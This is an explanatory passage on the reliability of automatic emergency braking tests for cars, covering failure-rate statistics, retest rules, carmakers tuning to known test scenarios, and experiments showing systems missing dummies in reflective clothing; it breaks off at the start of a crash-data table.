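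Testers know the results and have to work back to p. They usually rule out values of p that would make n clean runs too unlikely, and statisticians often set the limit at 5%. With that limit, the largest remaining value satisfies (1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on p | Chance that a car with p = 10% gets this far |
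|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | just under 1% | practically nil |

After three clean runs, a tester cannot rule out that the car fails six times in ten. The 63% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of how often the car fails, since a nearly perfect car would also have passed all three runs. The bound is based only on those runs, and a maker with thousands of runs of its own knows far more. For a long series of n clean runs, the bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many runs.

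### When runs are not independent

The formula assumes that p is the same in every run and that no result affects the next one. A collision can break the second assumption. NHTSA notes that even a fairly slow impact with a test target can knock the sensors behind the grille out of alignment, so the car may no longer represent the model as sold.

Shared conditions are a bigger problem. Five runs on one afternoon use the same car, the same dummy and much the same light. Suppose the light makes a car fail every run on one day in ten, and the car passes every run on all other days. Over the year it fails 10% of the time, but it has a 90% chance of passing all five runs on a given day, compared with 59% if the runs were independent. In this example, runs after the first on the same afternoon add no information about the car's performance over the year, whether there are four more or 59 more.

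Test rules deliberately narrow the conditions further. Under FMVSS 127, the American standard, NHTSA doesn't test when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and the car is heading within 25 degrees of it, because low sunlight can interfere with the sensors and make the results unrepeatable. This makes comparisons fairer, but it also removes some of the situations in which a car's behaviour varies most, so the failure probability the crew measures applies only to the remaining, easier conditions.

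### How much nominally identical runs differ

In 2025, Czech researchers turned a Škoda Superb left across the path of a soft dummy car on a proving ground. Their paper, *Field Testing of ADAS Technologies in Naturalistic Driving Conditions* (2025), reports that both the warning and the automatic braking varied between runs that were meant to be identical. In the successful runs, the car braked at up to 0.64 g (6.3 m/s²). In others, it detected the target only after the time to collision had fallen below the system's thresholds for acting, and the car hit the target.

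The researchers attribute the variation to differences in the human driving and to how easily the car could detect the target. Only the second is a property of the car and its target. A person never turns in at exactly the same moment twice, which is why official testers use robots. James Buck of the test laboratory HORIBA MIRA told Auto Express, in *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, that a steering robot lets his team repeat a manoeuvre a hundred times and isolate the car's performance. The Škoda tests therefore probably overstate how much the same car's performance would vary if a robot drove the approach.

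Results still vary when the approach is better controlled. In its research for FMVSS 127, NHTSA tested six cars from model year 2023, usually with five runs for each combination of pedestrian scenario, speed and lighting. It reports that a Toyota Corolla avoided the dummy in two runs of a night-time test and hit it in the other three, at about 5 km/h or less. Another car passed every test with a vehicle ahead except the hardest test with a braking car, in which it avoided contact in two of five runs. Two successes in five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%.

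To find the source of such variation, engineers can start with the logs. If the speed or path went outside its limits, the crew made a mistake and the run doesn't count. If everything stayed within the limits, they can run the recorded sensor data through the software again. Frozen software should give the same output for the same input, so a difference between two runs must have started in the input, even if it was only a fold in the dummy's jacket. Such a small cause doesn't excuse the car, because real pedestrians vary far more than a dummy on a platform does, and a car whose success depends on a few centimetres has very little margin.

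In the earlier example at 50 km/h, the brakes had to trigger 0.97 seconds before impact. We can calculate the effect of margin by assuming that the actual trigger time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, or about one camera frame.

| Average trigger, compared with the latest safe moment | Share of runs that end in contact |
|---|---|
| exactly at the latest safe moment | 50% |
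| 0.1 seconds earlier | 16% |
| 0.2 seconds earlier | 2.3% |
| 0.3 seconds earlier | 0.1% |

A maker can thus make an erratic car dependable without reducing the scatter, by having it brake a fifth or a third of a second sooner. Braking sooner also raises the risk of false activations. Much of the dispute over retest rules is about this tradeoff.

### Two passes out of three, or one out of one

UN Regulation 152, which covers automatic braking in cars and vans in Europe and many other countries, allows an occasional failure. The laboratory runs each test twice. If one run fails, it may repeat the test once, and two passes are enough. A system that succeeds 70% of the time has a 49% chance of passing the first two runs and a 29.4% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7) of passing after one failure. The retest therefore raises this rather poor system's overall chance of passing from 49% to about 78%.

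The two-of-three rule would be lenient on its own, but the regulation also caps failures. Failed runs may make up no more than 10% of the runs with a car as the target, and no more than 10% of those with a pedestrian. The laboratory must look for the cause of every failed run, and it may test at other speeds if the set-up wasn't to blame. The cap considerably lowers the chance of passing. The table shows the chance of passing ten tests, assuming the same success rate in each.

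| Success rate per run | One run per test, all must pass | Two of three per test, no cap | Two of three per test, with the 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| 90% | 35% | 75% | 58% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

With the cap, the 70% system does no better than with one run per test, while the 99% system is almost certain to pass. The proper statistical argument for retests is that extra runs help distinguish an isolated failure from a recurring one. Manufacturers wanted a rule of this kind from the start. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, their organisation OICA backed a statistical treatment of unsuccessful tests, but the UN working party deleted the paragraph and postponed the decision. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* dates the amendment on the number of runs and the analysis of failures to January 2021.

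Under FMVSS 127, the car must avoid contact in a single run, and in every run if NHTSA chooses to repeat the test. The UN regulation allows low-speed contact in some tests. Under NHTSA's earlier rating programme, a car had to achieve the required speed reduction in five runs out of seven. A system that succeeds 70% of the time would meet a five-of-seven rule 65% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would meet it 97% of the time. Such a rule is therefore slightly harder to pass than a single run for the weaker system and easier for the better one.

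Most of the industry wanted to keep retests. In comments on NHTSA's proposal, Bosch, other suppliers and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, would have accepted five passes in seven runs, while the electric carmaker Rivian preferred to average the speed reduction over three to five runs. The Alliance and Porsche also suggested that three passes in a row should be enough, which would be harder to achieve than a single pass if it were the only condition. MEMA, a suppliers' association, argued that no laboratory can reproduce conditions exactly, so no maker can guarantee that a system will perform at its best every time. Bosch reported trouble getting reproducible results from combined sensors at about 75 km/h. Fiat Chrysler asked why cars in NHTSA's own tests had passed some runs and failed others, and warned that a ban on contact would force early braking decisions.

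NHTSA replied that the variation was to be expected, because makers design to the thresholds a programme sets and nobody had designed those cars to meet the new requirements. It said that failures should not be allowed on a test track, where conditions are close to ideal, and that retests suit a new technology better than a mature one. The motoring organisation AAA also objected to repeats, because they would make it unclear whether a car that has already passed should be tested again.

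The margin calculation supports NHTSA's view that a maker can design much of the variation away, but it also supports the makers' complaint about the earlier braking this requires. A car that passes 99% of its runs has only a 61% chance of passing 50 in a row. To have a 99% chance of passing all 50, with the scatter assumed above, the brakes would have to trigger about 0.35 seconds before the latest safe moment, when the car is nearly 5 metres further away. NHTSA answers that well-designed systems will not brake falsely. FMVSS 127 includes two tests for needless braking, one with a steel plate in the road and one with a car parked on either side, but NHTSA itself describes these as only a minimum.

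NHTSA used a looser standard to show that the rule is achievable than the rule itself sets. It counted a car as meeting the requirements for a vehicle ahead if the car avoided contact at least once in every condition, even though in one condition it did so in only two of five runs. At that rate, the car would fail an official run in that condition more often than not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, gave NHTSA broader figures from its own, different tests. In those tests, 33 of 194 systems avoided the pedestrian dummy in every daytime condition, and 12 of 114 did so in every nighttime condition.

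A single run is almost worthless as a measurement, because a pass only puts an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. It makes more sense as an inspection. The maker certifies that the car would pass any valid run, so it has to do many runs itself, and NHTSA's run gives it a reason to be honest about them.

The rule's future is uncertain. NHTSA left it largely unchanged after the makers' petitions in 2024, and the Alliance's court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to The National Law Review. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, which announces the proposed extension to 2031, NHTSA describes the trouble at high speed and in low light as one of avoiding contact *consistently*. In the notice itself, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency cites "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply", whereas in 2024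 it found the requirements within reach. The announcement mentions a procedure for checking that the system can detect its own faults, but no return to retests. The agency invites comments and data on false braking and on whether the standard is practicable, so the makers can reopen the matter. Safety advocates quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, call the delay unnecessary.

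### One point in a large space

More runs would lower the upper bound, but only for the test the crew repeats. The scenario space is the set of all parameter combinations that a scenario description allows. The parameters are car speed, walking speed, impact point and light level, as well as coat and background if the description includes them. Each combination has its own failure probability, and safety on the road depends on the weighted average of these probabilities. A thousand clean runs at 40 km/h with an impact point of 25% put the failure probability there below 0.3%, but they give no upper bound for 47 km/h with an impact point of 35%.

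Suppose a car always passes in 95% of the space and always fails in the remaining 5%. A crew that picks one point in the good part can repeat the test for ever and never see a failure. If the crew draws a new point at random for each run instead, 59 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The formula for the upper bound is the same in both cases, but p refers to whatever the runs were drawn from. (Testers can improve on plain random draws, which are very slow at finding rare failures.)

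Engineers used to close this gap with a worst-case argument. If a mechanical part survives the hardest load, it will survive lighter ones. In *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches*, Seiniger, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, explains that this argument fails for programmable systems because their results need not get steadily worse as a test gets harder. Passing the worst case therefore doesn't guarantee passing a milder one. The detectors and braking rules described earlier behaved this way.

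His remedy is to write the requirement for the whole range and leave the test points open. Regulation 131, the newer UN rule for lorries and buses, has a table of permitted impact speeds: zero up to a closing speed of 70 km/h, 28 km/h at 80, and 42 km/h at 90, with interpolation in between. The laboratory drives a short list of standard tests but may add others at any speed in the range. Metal guardrails and signposts beside the road do not excuse a failure, and the system may not switch off or change its strategy without good reason when conditions differ from those in the standard tests. European authorities can also retest a vehicle after its approval, at points they choose.

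This means the test point is no longer known in advance, but five extra runs still give an authority only five more results. Seiniger concedes that nobody can test every combination and that it is unclear how to prove a change of strategy. The European Commission's *UN R152* (2022) proposed giving testers of cars the same freedom. In January 2026 the UN working party was still due to discuss how to make automatic braking more reliable, according to its agenda in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems*.

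### Tuning to the known points

Carmakers know the test scenarios years ahead and work hardest on them because they are scored. A pass in a known scenario is therefore a worse guide to how the car handles other scenarios than a pass in a randomly chosen one. If a car fails in 5% of possible scenarios, a random scenario has a 5% chance of exposing a failure, but a published one has almost no chance because the maker will have found and fixed any failure there.

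Fixing it may be entirely honest. An engineer who lowers a threshold until the car stops for the dummy at 60 km/h has probably helped real pedestrians too. The change is a problem if it works only for the dummy, or only on an empty track. Seiniger recalls the diesel emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars worked properly during approval tests but not on the road. He writes that some of this was clever optimisation and some was illegal.

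Euro NCAP officials say openly that tuning happens in crash avoidance. Adriano Palao, who manages its tests of driver assistance, told Auto Express that some makers were "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests", while others took a consistent approach aimed at real roads. His evidence came from a programme of small changes that Euro NCAP had begun about two and a half years earlier. Testers moved the car slightly to one side, or put another car next to the target, and he said the effect on performance was "tremendous". Michiel van Ratingen, the organisation's secretary general, makes a more general argument about incentives. In Smy's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, he says that engineers who are paid to deliver five stars will optimise for five stars, and calls this the downside of Euro NCAP. His answer is to define a range and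 test anywhere inside it. (Euro NCAP already draws some of its test points at random.)

Neither interview names a car or gives a figure, and the evidence supports a narrower claim than Palao's. A large drop in performance after a small change to the test shows that the system is fragile near the test point, but not that anyone made it so on purpose. Learned perception can be fragile without any tuning, for instance if many of its training images show test dummies on empty tracks. To distinguish tuning from general fragility, a tester would have to compare performance at published points with performance at equally difficult unpublished ones. If the car does clearly better at the published points, the maker has fitted it to the test, deliberately or not, and the danger to pedestrians is the same either way.

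The industry has also used the tuning argument. According to NHTSA, the Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, opposed the agency's two tests for false braking and said that a maker could program a car to pass any specific test of that kind. The same reasoning applies to tests in which the car is supposed to brake.

### What a pass and a fail are still worth

A passed run still proves that the sensors, software and brakes can together stop the car for a pedestrian dummy in at least one case. Few cars could have done so twenty years ago, and a car that cannot recognise a pedestrian at all will not stop by luck. A short series also screens out very bad systems quite well, since a car that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of passing five runs.

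Cars can sometimes handle conditions well beyond those in standard tests. In 2020, the rating programme and a voluntary industry agreement covered speeds only up to 40 km/h for a stationary vehicle ahead. When NHTSA tested eleven cars that year, three avoided contact at speeds up to 72 km/h and the other eight did not. A buyer could not have identified those three from results at 40 km/h.

A failure carries more information than a pass. If the failure probability p were below 5%, a car would fail its first run less than one time in twenty, so a failure in a single valid run puts a 95% lower bound of 5% on p. To show with the same confidence that p is at most 5%, a tester needs 59 clean runs. A failure on a dry, empty track also suggests that the car would do no better on wet and crowded streets, which are usually harder. The crew does have to make sure that the car was at fault. Seiniger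 favours a limited right to retest because an artificial target never fully matches a real road user and can itself cause a malfunction. But a retest that simply replaces the failed result discards the most informative run.

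## What happened when testers changed the target or the scene

While Euro NCAP was preparing its 2026 rules, its laboratories repeated standard tests with small changes, such as a few traffic cones beside the road. Motoring clubs and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have run similar experiments, mostly by changing the dummy's clothes. A crew runs a baseline test several times, changes one thing and runs it again. If the car, the speed and the track stay the same, any difference comes from the change or from chance.

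### Cones, parked cars and a turned target

Palao and colleagues list twenty variations that testers tried on four unnamed cars. In one baseline test, an adult dummy crossed from the far side of the road. In the other, a dummy car stood directly ahead.

| What changed | Pedestrian test | Stationary-car test |
|---|---|---|
| Road and roadside | speed bump (full or half overlap), parked car on the near side, roadside object, cones | the same five, graded as a set |
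| Other road users | stopped car in the opposite direction, cyclist partly hiding the pedestrian | standing cyclist and a jogger on the spot, graded as a set |
| Clothing | high-visibility jacket, dark dress | none |
| The target itself | legs not moving, jogging on the spot, two pedestrians together | dummy car turned by 45, 135 or 180 degrees |
| Steering | weaving by about 20 cm or 40 cm | weaving, both sizes graded together |

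For each car and variation, the testers graded how many runs went worse: none, fewer than half, more than half, or all. They don't give the number of runs, so "more than half" could mean two out of three or eleven out of twenty. They call the work exploratory and qualitative. It can show that a change matters to some cars, but not how common the weakness is.

Most systems handled different speeds and impact points except when they had little time to react, for instance when a child came out from behind parked cars with a planned impact point of 25%. Such cases are harder for any system. More surprisingly, some cars that had done well in the baseline braked far less in easy tests when a car was parked on the near side while a cyclist crossed from the far side, when cones stood along the car's path, or when an object hid part of the pedestrian.

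Cones don't lengthen the stopping distance, and small ones beside the path don't hide an adult, so if a car brakes less because of them, the cause must be in its software. The detector may have scored the dummy lower against a busier background. The testers describe the cones as a misleading road layout, so the braking rules may instead have predicted a different path for the car. An engineer can't determine which of these happened from the test result alone.

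The steering tests are ambiguous for another reason. A car that fails to brake in them may be doing what its engineers intended. Weaving leaves the scene unchanged but shifts the car's predicted path. It can also look like a driver steering around the danger, and makers deliberately let drivers override the brake.

Some of the changes to the dummy also make it less like a person. A dummy that glides across the road with still legs can show whether a system relies on leg movement, but pedestrians don't cross like that. People do jog on the spot at the kerb, though ISO rules this out for standard dummies.

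A Swedish project called VERDAS, which advised Euro NCAP on the variations, was more cautious, adding one ordinary piece of street furniture at a time. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues describe two of its proposals, which draw on crash records. One puts a row of four bollards in front of the dummy's path in the near-side crossing. The other puts a signpost with two signs on a traffic island in the far-side crossing. The post is 7 cm thick and the usual adult dummy is about 50 cm wide, so the post alone would hide only a small part of the dummy at any moment. If a car brakes later when the post is there, a blocked view is unlikely to be the reason.

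The project ran its variations on a track with three systems already on the market and compared each variation with the plain crossing test. For the results, Petersson and colleagues refer readers to the project's final report, which gives examples of how the additions affected performance. Even complete results from three systems would be weak evidence about cars in general.

### High-visibility clothes, by day and by night

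The clothing experiments are easier to assess because the testers published results for each car. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) lists all 80 runs. Each of four cars approached at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed at 5 km/h, timed to meet the middle of the car's front. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. American road workers and emergency crews commonly wear this outfit, known as ANSI Class 3. At night, the car's dipped headlights were the only lighting.

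The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the car did not touch the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the four cars together avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothes and in 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes. These similar totals obscure how badly the Accord did with the high-visibility clothes. It neither warned nor braked in any of those five runs, and hit the dummy at about 40 km/h each time.

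The Accord had responded in three of the five night runs with ordinary clothes. If the outfit had no effect, all three responses would fall among those runs about 8% of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The Malibu's apparent improvement, from one success to three, is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large about a quarter of the time.

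The effect of darkness is much clearer. Counting both outfits, the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten daytime runs but in only two of ten at night. The recorded braking times also suggest that perception was the cause, since the light had changed but the brakes and the dummy had not. By day, the Accord always started braking at a time to collision between 1.01 and 1.06 seconds. At night, it braked in only three runs, starting at 0.53, 0.77 and 0.90 seconds.

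A person drove the cars and could stray up to 30 cm from the planned line, six times as far as Euro NCAP allows on a straight approach. This could have caused some of the variation between runs. But the same limit applied by day, when the Accord's braking times hardly varied.

Two of the Malibu's night runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes show that triggering the brakes promptly isn't always enough to prevent a collision. In both, the brakes came on almost 9 metres from the dummy, with 0.8 seconds left. The car stopped in time in one run but hit the dummy at 35 km/h in the other. It lost so little speed in the second run that its average deceleration must have been less than 2 m/s², a fraction of full braking. Perhaps the system lost track of the dummy and eased off, or perhaps it never became confident enough to brake fully. The published figures don't show which happened.

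The Tesla did worst with an ordinary dummy in daylight, which should have been the easiest condition. It warned the driver in all five runs, but the emergency brake never came on. AAA's driver lifted off the accelerator after each warning, as the procedure required, and the car slowed gently through regenerative braking, in which the electric motor acts as a generator. In three runs this was enough for the car to miss the dummy, by 14 to 22 cm. In the other two, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. AAA's explanation for the lack of emergency braking, that regenerative braking was sufficient, doesn't account for those two runs.

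Cars have improved in this test. When AAA ran it at night in 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 runs, with no warning. The Camry has now avoided the dummy in all 20 runs, which covered day and night and both outfits. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the formula for clean runs.

### Reflective strips and street lighting

IIHS gave the year's first warning about reflective clothing in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025). Testers drove three small SUVs from model year 2023 at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing at night, varying the dummy's clothes and the street lighting together. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with 3 cm-wide reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The lighting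 at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one. The results for the other two cars come from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The table shows the average speed reduction before impact with dipped headlights, where 100% would mean no collision.

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
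|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Human drivers quickly recognise a walking person from strips on the joints, because the strips trace a familiar pattern of movement. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all for the target wearing them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered separate bright pieces rather than a whole person.

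Varying the light as well as the clothes helps separate two causes of failure. With the dummy in black and no street lighting, switching from dipped to full-beam headlights raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0 to 40% and the Mazda's from 30 to 68%, so these systems had too little light to handle dark clothes. With reflective strips, adding street lighting made no difference, so a lack of light can't fully explain the failures.

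A garment's effect also depended on the lighting. For the Mazda, the reflective jacket was 23 percentage points better than black clothes without street lighting and 27 points better at 10 lux, but 22 points worse at 20 lux. A tester who tried the jacket only on an unlit road would have concluded that it helps. If such interactions are common, testers can't change one thing at a time and add up the effects.

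These figures rest on very few runs. The researchers tested each car on 26 combinations of clothes, lighting and crossing direction in 53 to 59 runs, or just over two runs per combination. They stopped early when a car clearly failed or succeeded. Most cells in the table therefore average about four runs, two from each side, so one complete failure could lower a cell by about 25 points. One such failure might explain the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% under brighter lights. The zeros for the strips are more reliable because two cars scored zero at three light levels.

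Before this study, the Forester had earned the institute's highest night-time rating for pedestrian braking, "superior", and the CR-V a rating of "advanced". In the rating test the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. In the new experiment, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs. (The institute had not rated the CX-5 at night. It hit the dummy in 88%.)

Kidd and Spivey did not establish whether strips on the fluorescent fabric that road workers wear would cause the same problem. In AAA's tests later that year, such strips may have caused it at night for one car out of four.

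### Six cars at their limits

In October 2026, ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, published a test of six cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. All runs took place in the dark. For each car and scenario, the testers first found the highest speed at which the car could avoid an ordinary dummy. Then they changed the dummy's clothes and used that speed as the reference.

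All six cars avoided a collision with an adult dummy in an ordinary safety vest. When the dummy wore the standard workwear of builders, police or rescue crews, almost all of them recognised it too late or not at all. All six recognised a child in dark clothes, but nearly every system failed when the child wore reflective clothes and a school bag. Only the Mercedes recognised a child dressed this way running out from behind a parked car. The Mercedes also had trouble with the workwear, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, and warned late or braked too little to prevent contact.

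Testing each car at its own limit makes the experiment very sensitive, because even a slight delay can cause a collision that might not have happened at a lower speed. As ADAC points out, the cars' results also can't be ranked against each other, because each car had a different reference speed.

Because the reference speed was the highest at which a car succeeded, a car near its limit could have passed once by luck and then failed a repeat with nothing changed. But all six cars passed again at that speed with the adult in a vest, so luck is a poor explanation for nearly all of them failing with workwear. The child's test had no such check. However, ADAC reports that some cars did not brake at all, and a car that is merely short of time would usually brake late.

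ADAC attributes the failures to software that misclassifies road users, and thinks updates could fix many of them. Its experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground, as on work trousers, cause the errors, according to dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. That would explain why the vest did no harm. It also fits the Mazda in the American tests, which slowed for the reflective jacket but not for strips on the limbs. It doesn't fit the Honda CR-V, which didn't slow for a dummy in a reflective jacket and plain black trousers even at 20 lux, a light level at which it slowed somewhat for a dummy all in black.

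AAA's results with similar workwear were milder. Two of its four cars avoided the dummy in every night run, and a third car did so in three of five. But the two clubs used different cars, and AAA ran its cars at 40 km/h, which may have been well below the highest speed at which some of them could avoid the dummy. The garments also followed different national standards. Both experiments show that reflective clothing can make some systems fail, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

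ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothes because drivers notice the wearer much sooner. The club considers that benefit far greater than the risk that an automatic brake fails to respond.

### Fog and rain

Weather is harder to study on a track than clothing because testers can put the same jacket on a dummy twice but can't reproduce the same fog. Heute reports that ADAC examined how weather affects assistance systems and found that they can reach their limits in dense fog or heavy rain. Petersson and colleagues cite earlier track research in which performance fell as testers added realistic weather, lighting, clothing and surrounding objects.

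Bad weather should affect cameras and radars differently, so two cars that do equally well on a dry track could differ a great deal in fog. Rain reduces both the camera's view and the tyres' grip, so a car that hits the dummy on a wet track may still have recognised it in good time. To separate these effects, testers need to know when braking began as well as the impact speed. The simulated stop-sign approaches described earlier avoided this problem by measuring only the detectors' scores, but they used artificial fog.

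### Was it the eyes or the reflexes?

Euro NCAP sorts its variations into two groups. Perception variations change how the target or its surroundings look, for example through darkness or clutter. Decision and control variations change how the target moves, where it starts or how the driver behaves. Palao and colleagues found that decision and control variations more often had the greater effect, especially changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position. This may mean that the braking rules are more fragile than the learned perception.

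There is little published evidence for that pattern. Palao and colleagues cite the paper by Petersson and colleagues, which analyses crashes and traffic and contains no track results. None of the twenty variations that Palao and colleagues list changes the target's speed or starting position. They also warn that it is too early to draw strong conclusions about which group matters more.

In a separate experiment, described in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, mostly from the Spanish test company IDIADA, measured perception directly, without using the car's own emergency brake. They fitted a saloon with a production-grade camera and a long-range radar and recorded the list of objects each sensor produced. They drove at dummy cars in standard tests and then in altered ones, while satellite receivers tracked the target's true position to 2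 cm.

At every sensor update, the researchers took the detected object nearest to the target's true position and discarded it if it was too far away to be the target. They used the remaining detections to calculate the detection rate, which is the share of updates in which the sensor found the target, and the errors in measured position and speed. They did this for different distances to compare the standard and altered tests at the same range.

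The camera performed worst in darkness, where it detected the target less often and misjudged its distance and speed along the road. The changes had little effect on the radar, probably because it sends out its own signal. The exceptions included errors in distance when clutter stood nearby and a marked error in sideways position when the target was turned.

Turning the target also affected the camera, although Euro NCAP classes a change of heading under decision and control. At 100 to 150 metres the camera detected the turned car less often, and within 100 metres its distance errors were larger. The missed detections at long range probably matter little for emergency braking, because a car travelling at 80 km/h takes 4.5 seconds to cover 100 metres. Errors at close range matter more, since at 50 km/h an error of one metre changes when braking starts by 0.07 seconds.

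The change in apparent width is a plausible reason. A car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long appears 1.8 metres wide from directly behind, but about 3.2 metres wide when turned by 20 degrees. A camera system that estimates distance partly from apparent size could easily misjudge the turned car's distance.

So the two studies conflict less than they seem. Euro NCAP's groups are based on what the tester changes, while the sensor study measured which part of the system the change affects. A change in motion can also affect perception. Suppose a dummy normally walks 3 metres at full speed before it reaches the middle of the car's path, as in AAA's tests. If it starts a metre closer, the system has 0.7 seconds less to observe it, which means seven fewer images at ten a second. The tracker then has fewer detections to confirm that the dummy is there and estimate its speed. If the car brakes too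 late, the failure may have begun in perception even though the tester changed only the motion.

Perez and colleagues conclude that makers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, a one-time cost, rather than fitting better sensors to every car. That may be right for the dummy cars and sensors they tested. They did not test pedestrians, changes of clothing or bad weather, and in the crossing tests neither sensor detected the target early enough to be useful. They also used only one camera and one radar, so another maker's sensors might respond differently.

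Palao and colleagues consider the distinction between perception failures and braking-rule failures of limited value for consumer tests. A buyer needs to know whether the car brakes, whichever part is at fault. The distinction matters a great deal to the engineer who has to fix the car, because retuning the braking rules won't help if the pedestrian never appears on the car's list of detected objects. Recording that list during a whole-car test would usually show which part failed, but outside testers rarely have access to it.

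### Whether a dummy stands for a person

All these experiments assume that a car responds to a dummy as it would to a real road user. For a radar that only measures distance, engineers can check this by comparing the echoes from each. This check is much harder for a learned detector, because a dummy can match a person's height, colour and radar reflection but still differ in some detail that the network relies on.

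Perez and colleagues left changes of appearance out of their track tests because a failure could be an artefact of the test. They point out that manufacturers train perception systems to recognise real people and cars, and that nobody can guarantee these systems will still classify an altered dummy as a person. Suppose a detector scores a real pedestrian at 0.9 and the dummy at 0.6, and ignores anything at or below 0.5. If a reflective jacket lowers both scores by 0.2, the detector still registers the pedestrian at 0.7 but ignores the dummy at 0.4, and the car hits the dummy.

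A test with a dummy can also overstate how well a car detects people. If the training images included many pictures of the standard dummy, the software might give the dummy a score of 0.95 but a real person in an unusual coat only 0.45. The car would then pass the official test but hit the person. Kidd and Spivey similarly worry that strict specifications for dummies may encourage makers to design their software too narrowly, and they recommend that testers vary the dummies' clothes.

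Some evidence suggests that the dummy wasn't to blame for every failure. The Camry and the Model 3 stopped for the same dummy in the same workwear that the Accord did not respond to, and the Forester stopped for a dummy in reflective strips in all but one run. The altered dummies therefore still looked enough like people for some systems, so the Accord's maker can't argue that the task was impossible. The dummy could still explain the Accord's failure, because its detector may rely on different features and might do better with a real worker.

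How well a result with a dummy applies to real people also depends on what the tester changed. Reflective strips send light back to the camera in much the same way on a road worker as on a dummy, so there is good reason to take those failures seriously. When the dummy's legs don't move, the failure may occur only with dummies. Darkness is an intermediate case because it affects both people and dummies but may hide more of what makes a dummy look convincing.

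Testers could check this without driving at anyone by having volunteers and dummies walk past a parked car in the same clothes, at the same distances and under the same lights, and comparing the detection rates. They could use the method of Perez and colleagues to take the measurements if they had access to the car's own list of objects. A parked car can't reproduce the changing view of an approach, so the comparison would test only part of the problem. It would still show whether a jacket that hides a dummy from the software also hides a person.

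## Whether test scores predict crashes on the road

Crash records avoid the problem of dummies because they cover real people and cars. But they don't include crashes that automatic braking prevented, so researchers have to estimate how many crashes there would have been without it.

### Counting crashes that didn't happen

Researchers can compare the crash rates of cars with and without AEB, per unit of time or distance on the road. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) uses pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. However, the drivers may differ as well as the cars. If people who pay extra for AEB drive 20% fewer miles, a useless system will appear to prevent about 20% of crashes. Cicchino therefore compared cars of the same models with and without the optional system. The analysis also allowed for the driver's age and sex and the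 quality of the headlights, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), but cautious people may still be more likely to choose the option.

Another approach, quasi-induced exposure, needs only crash records. Researchers choose a type of control crash that the system shouldn't affect, usually one in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. They use the number of control crashes as a proxy for how much the cars drive, and in what traffic. If R is the number of relevant crashes and C the number of control crashes, they calculate the system's effectiveness by dividing R/C for cars with the system by R/C for cars without it, then subtracting the result from 1.

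The largest study of this kind is PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, and analyzes its data. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million cars of 168 models, which MITRE matched by vehicle identification number with police crash reports from 16 states. These are the counts for rear-end crashes between two vehicles.

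| | Cars with AEB | Cars without AEB |
|---|---|---|
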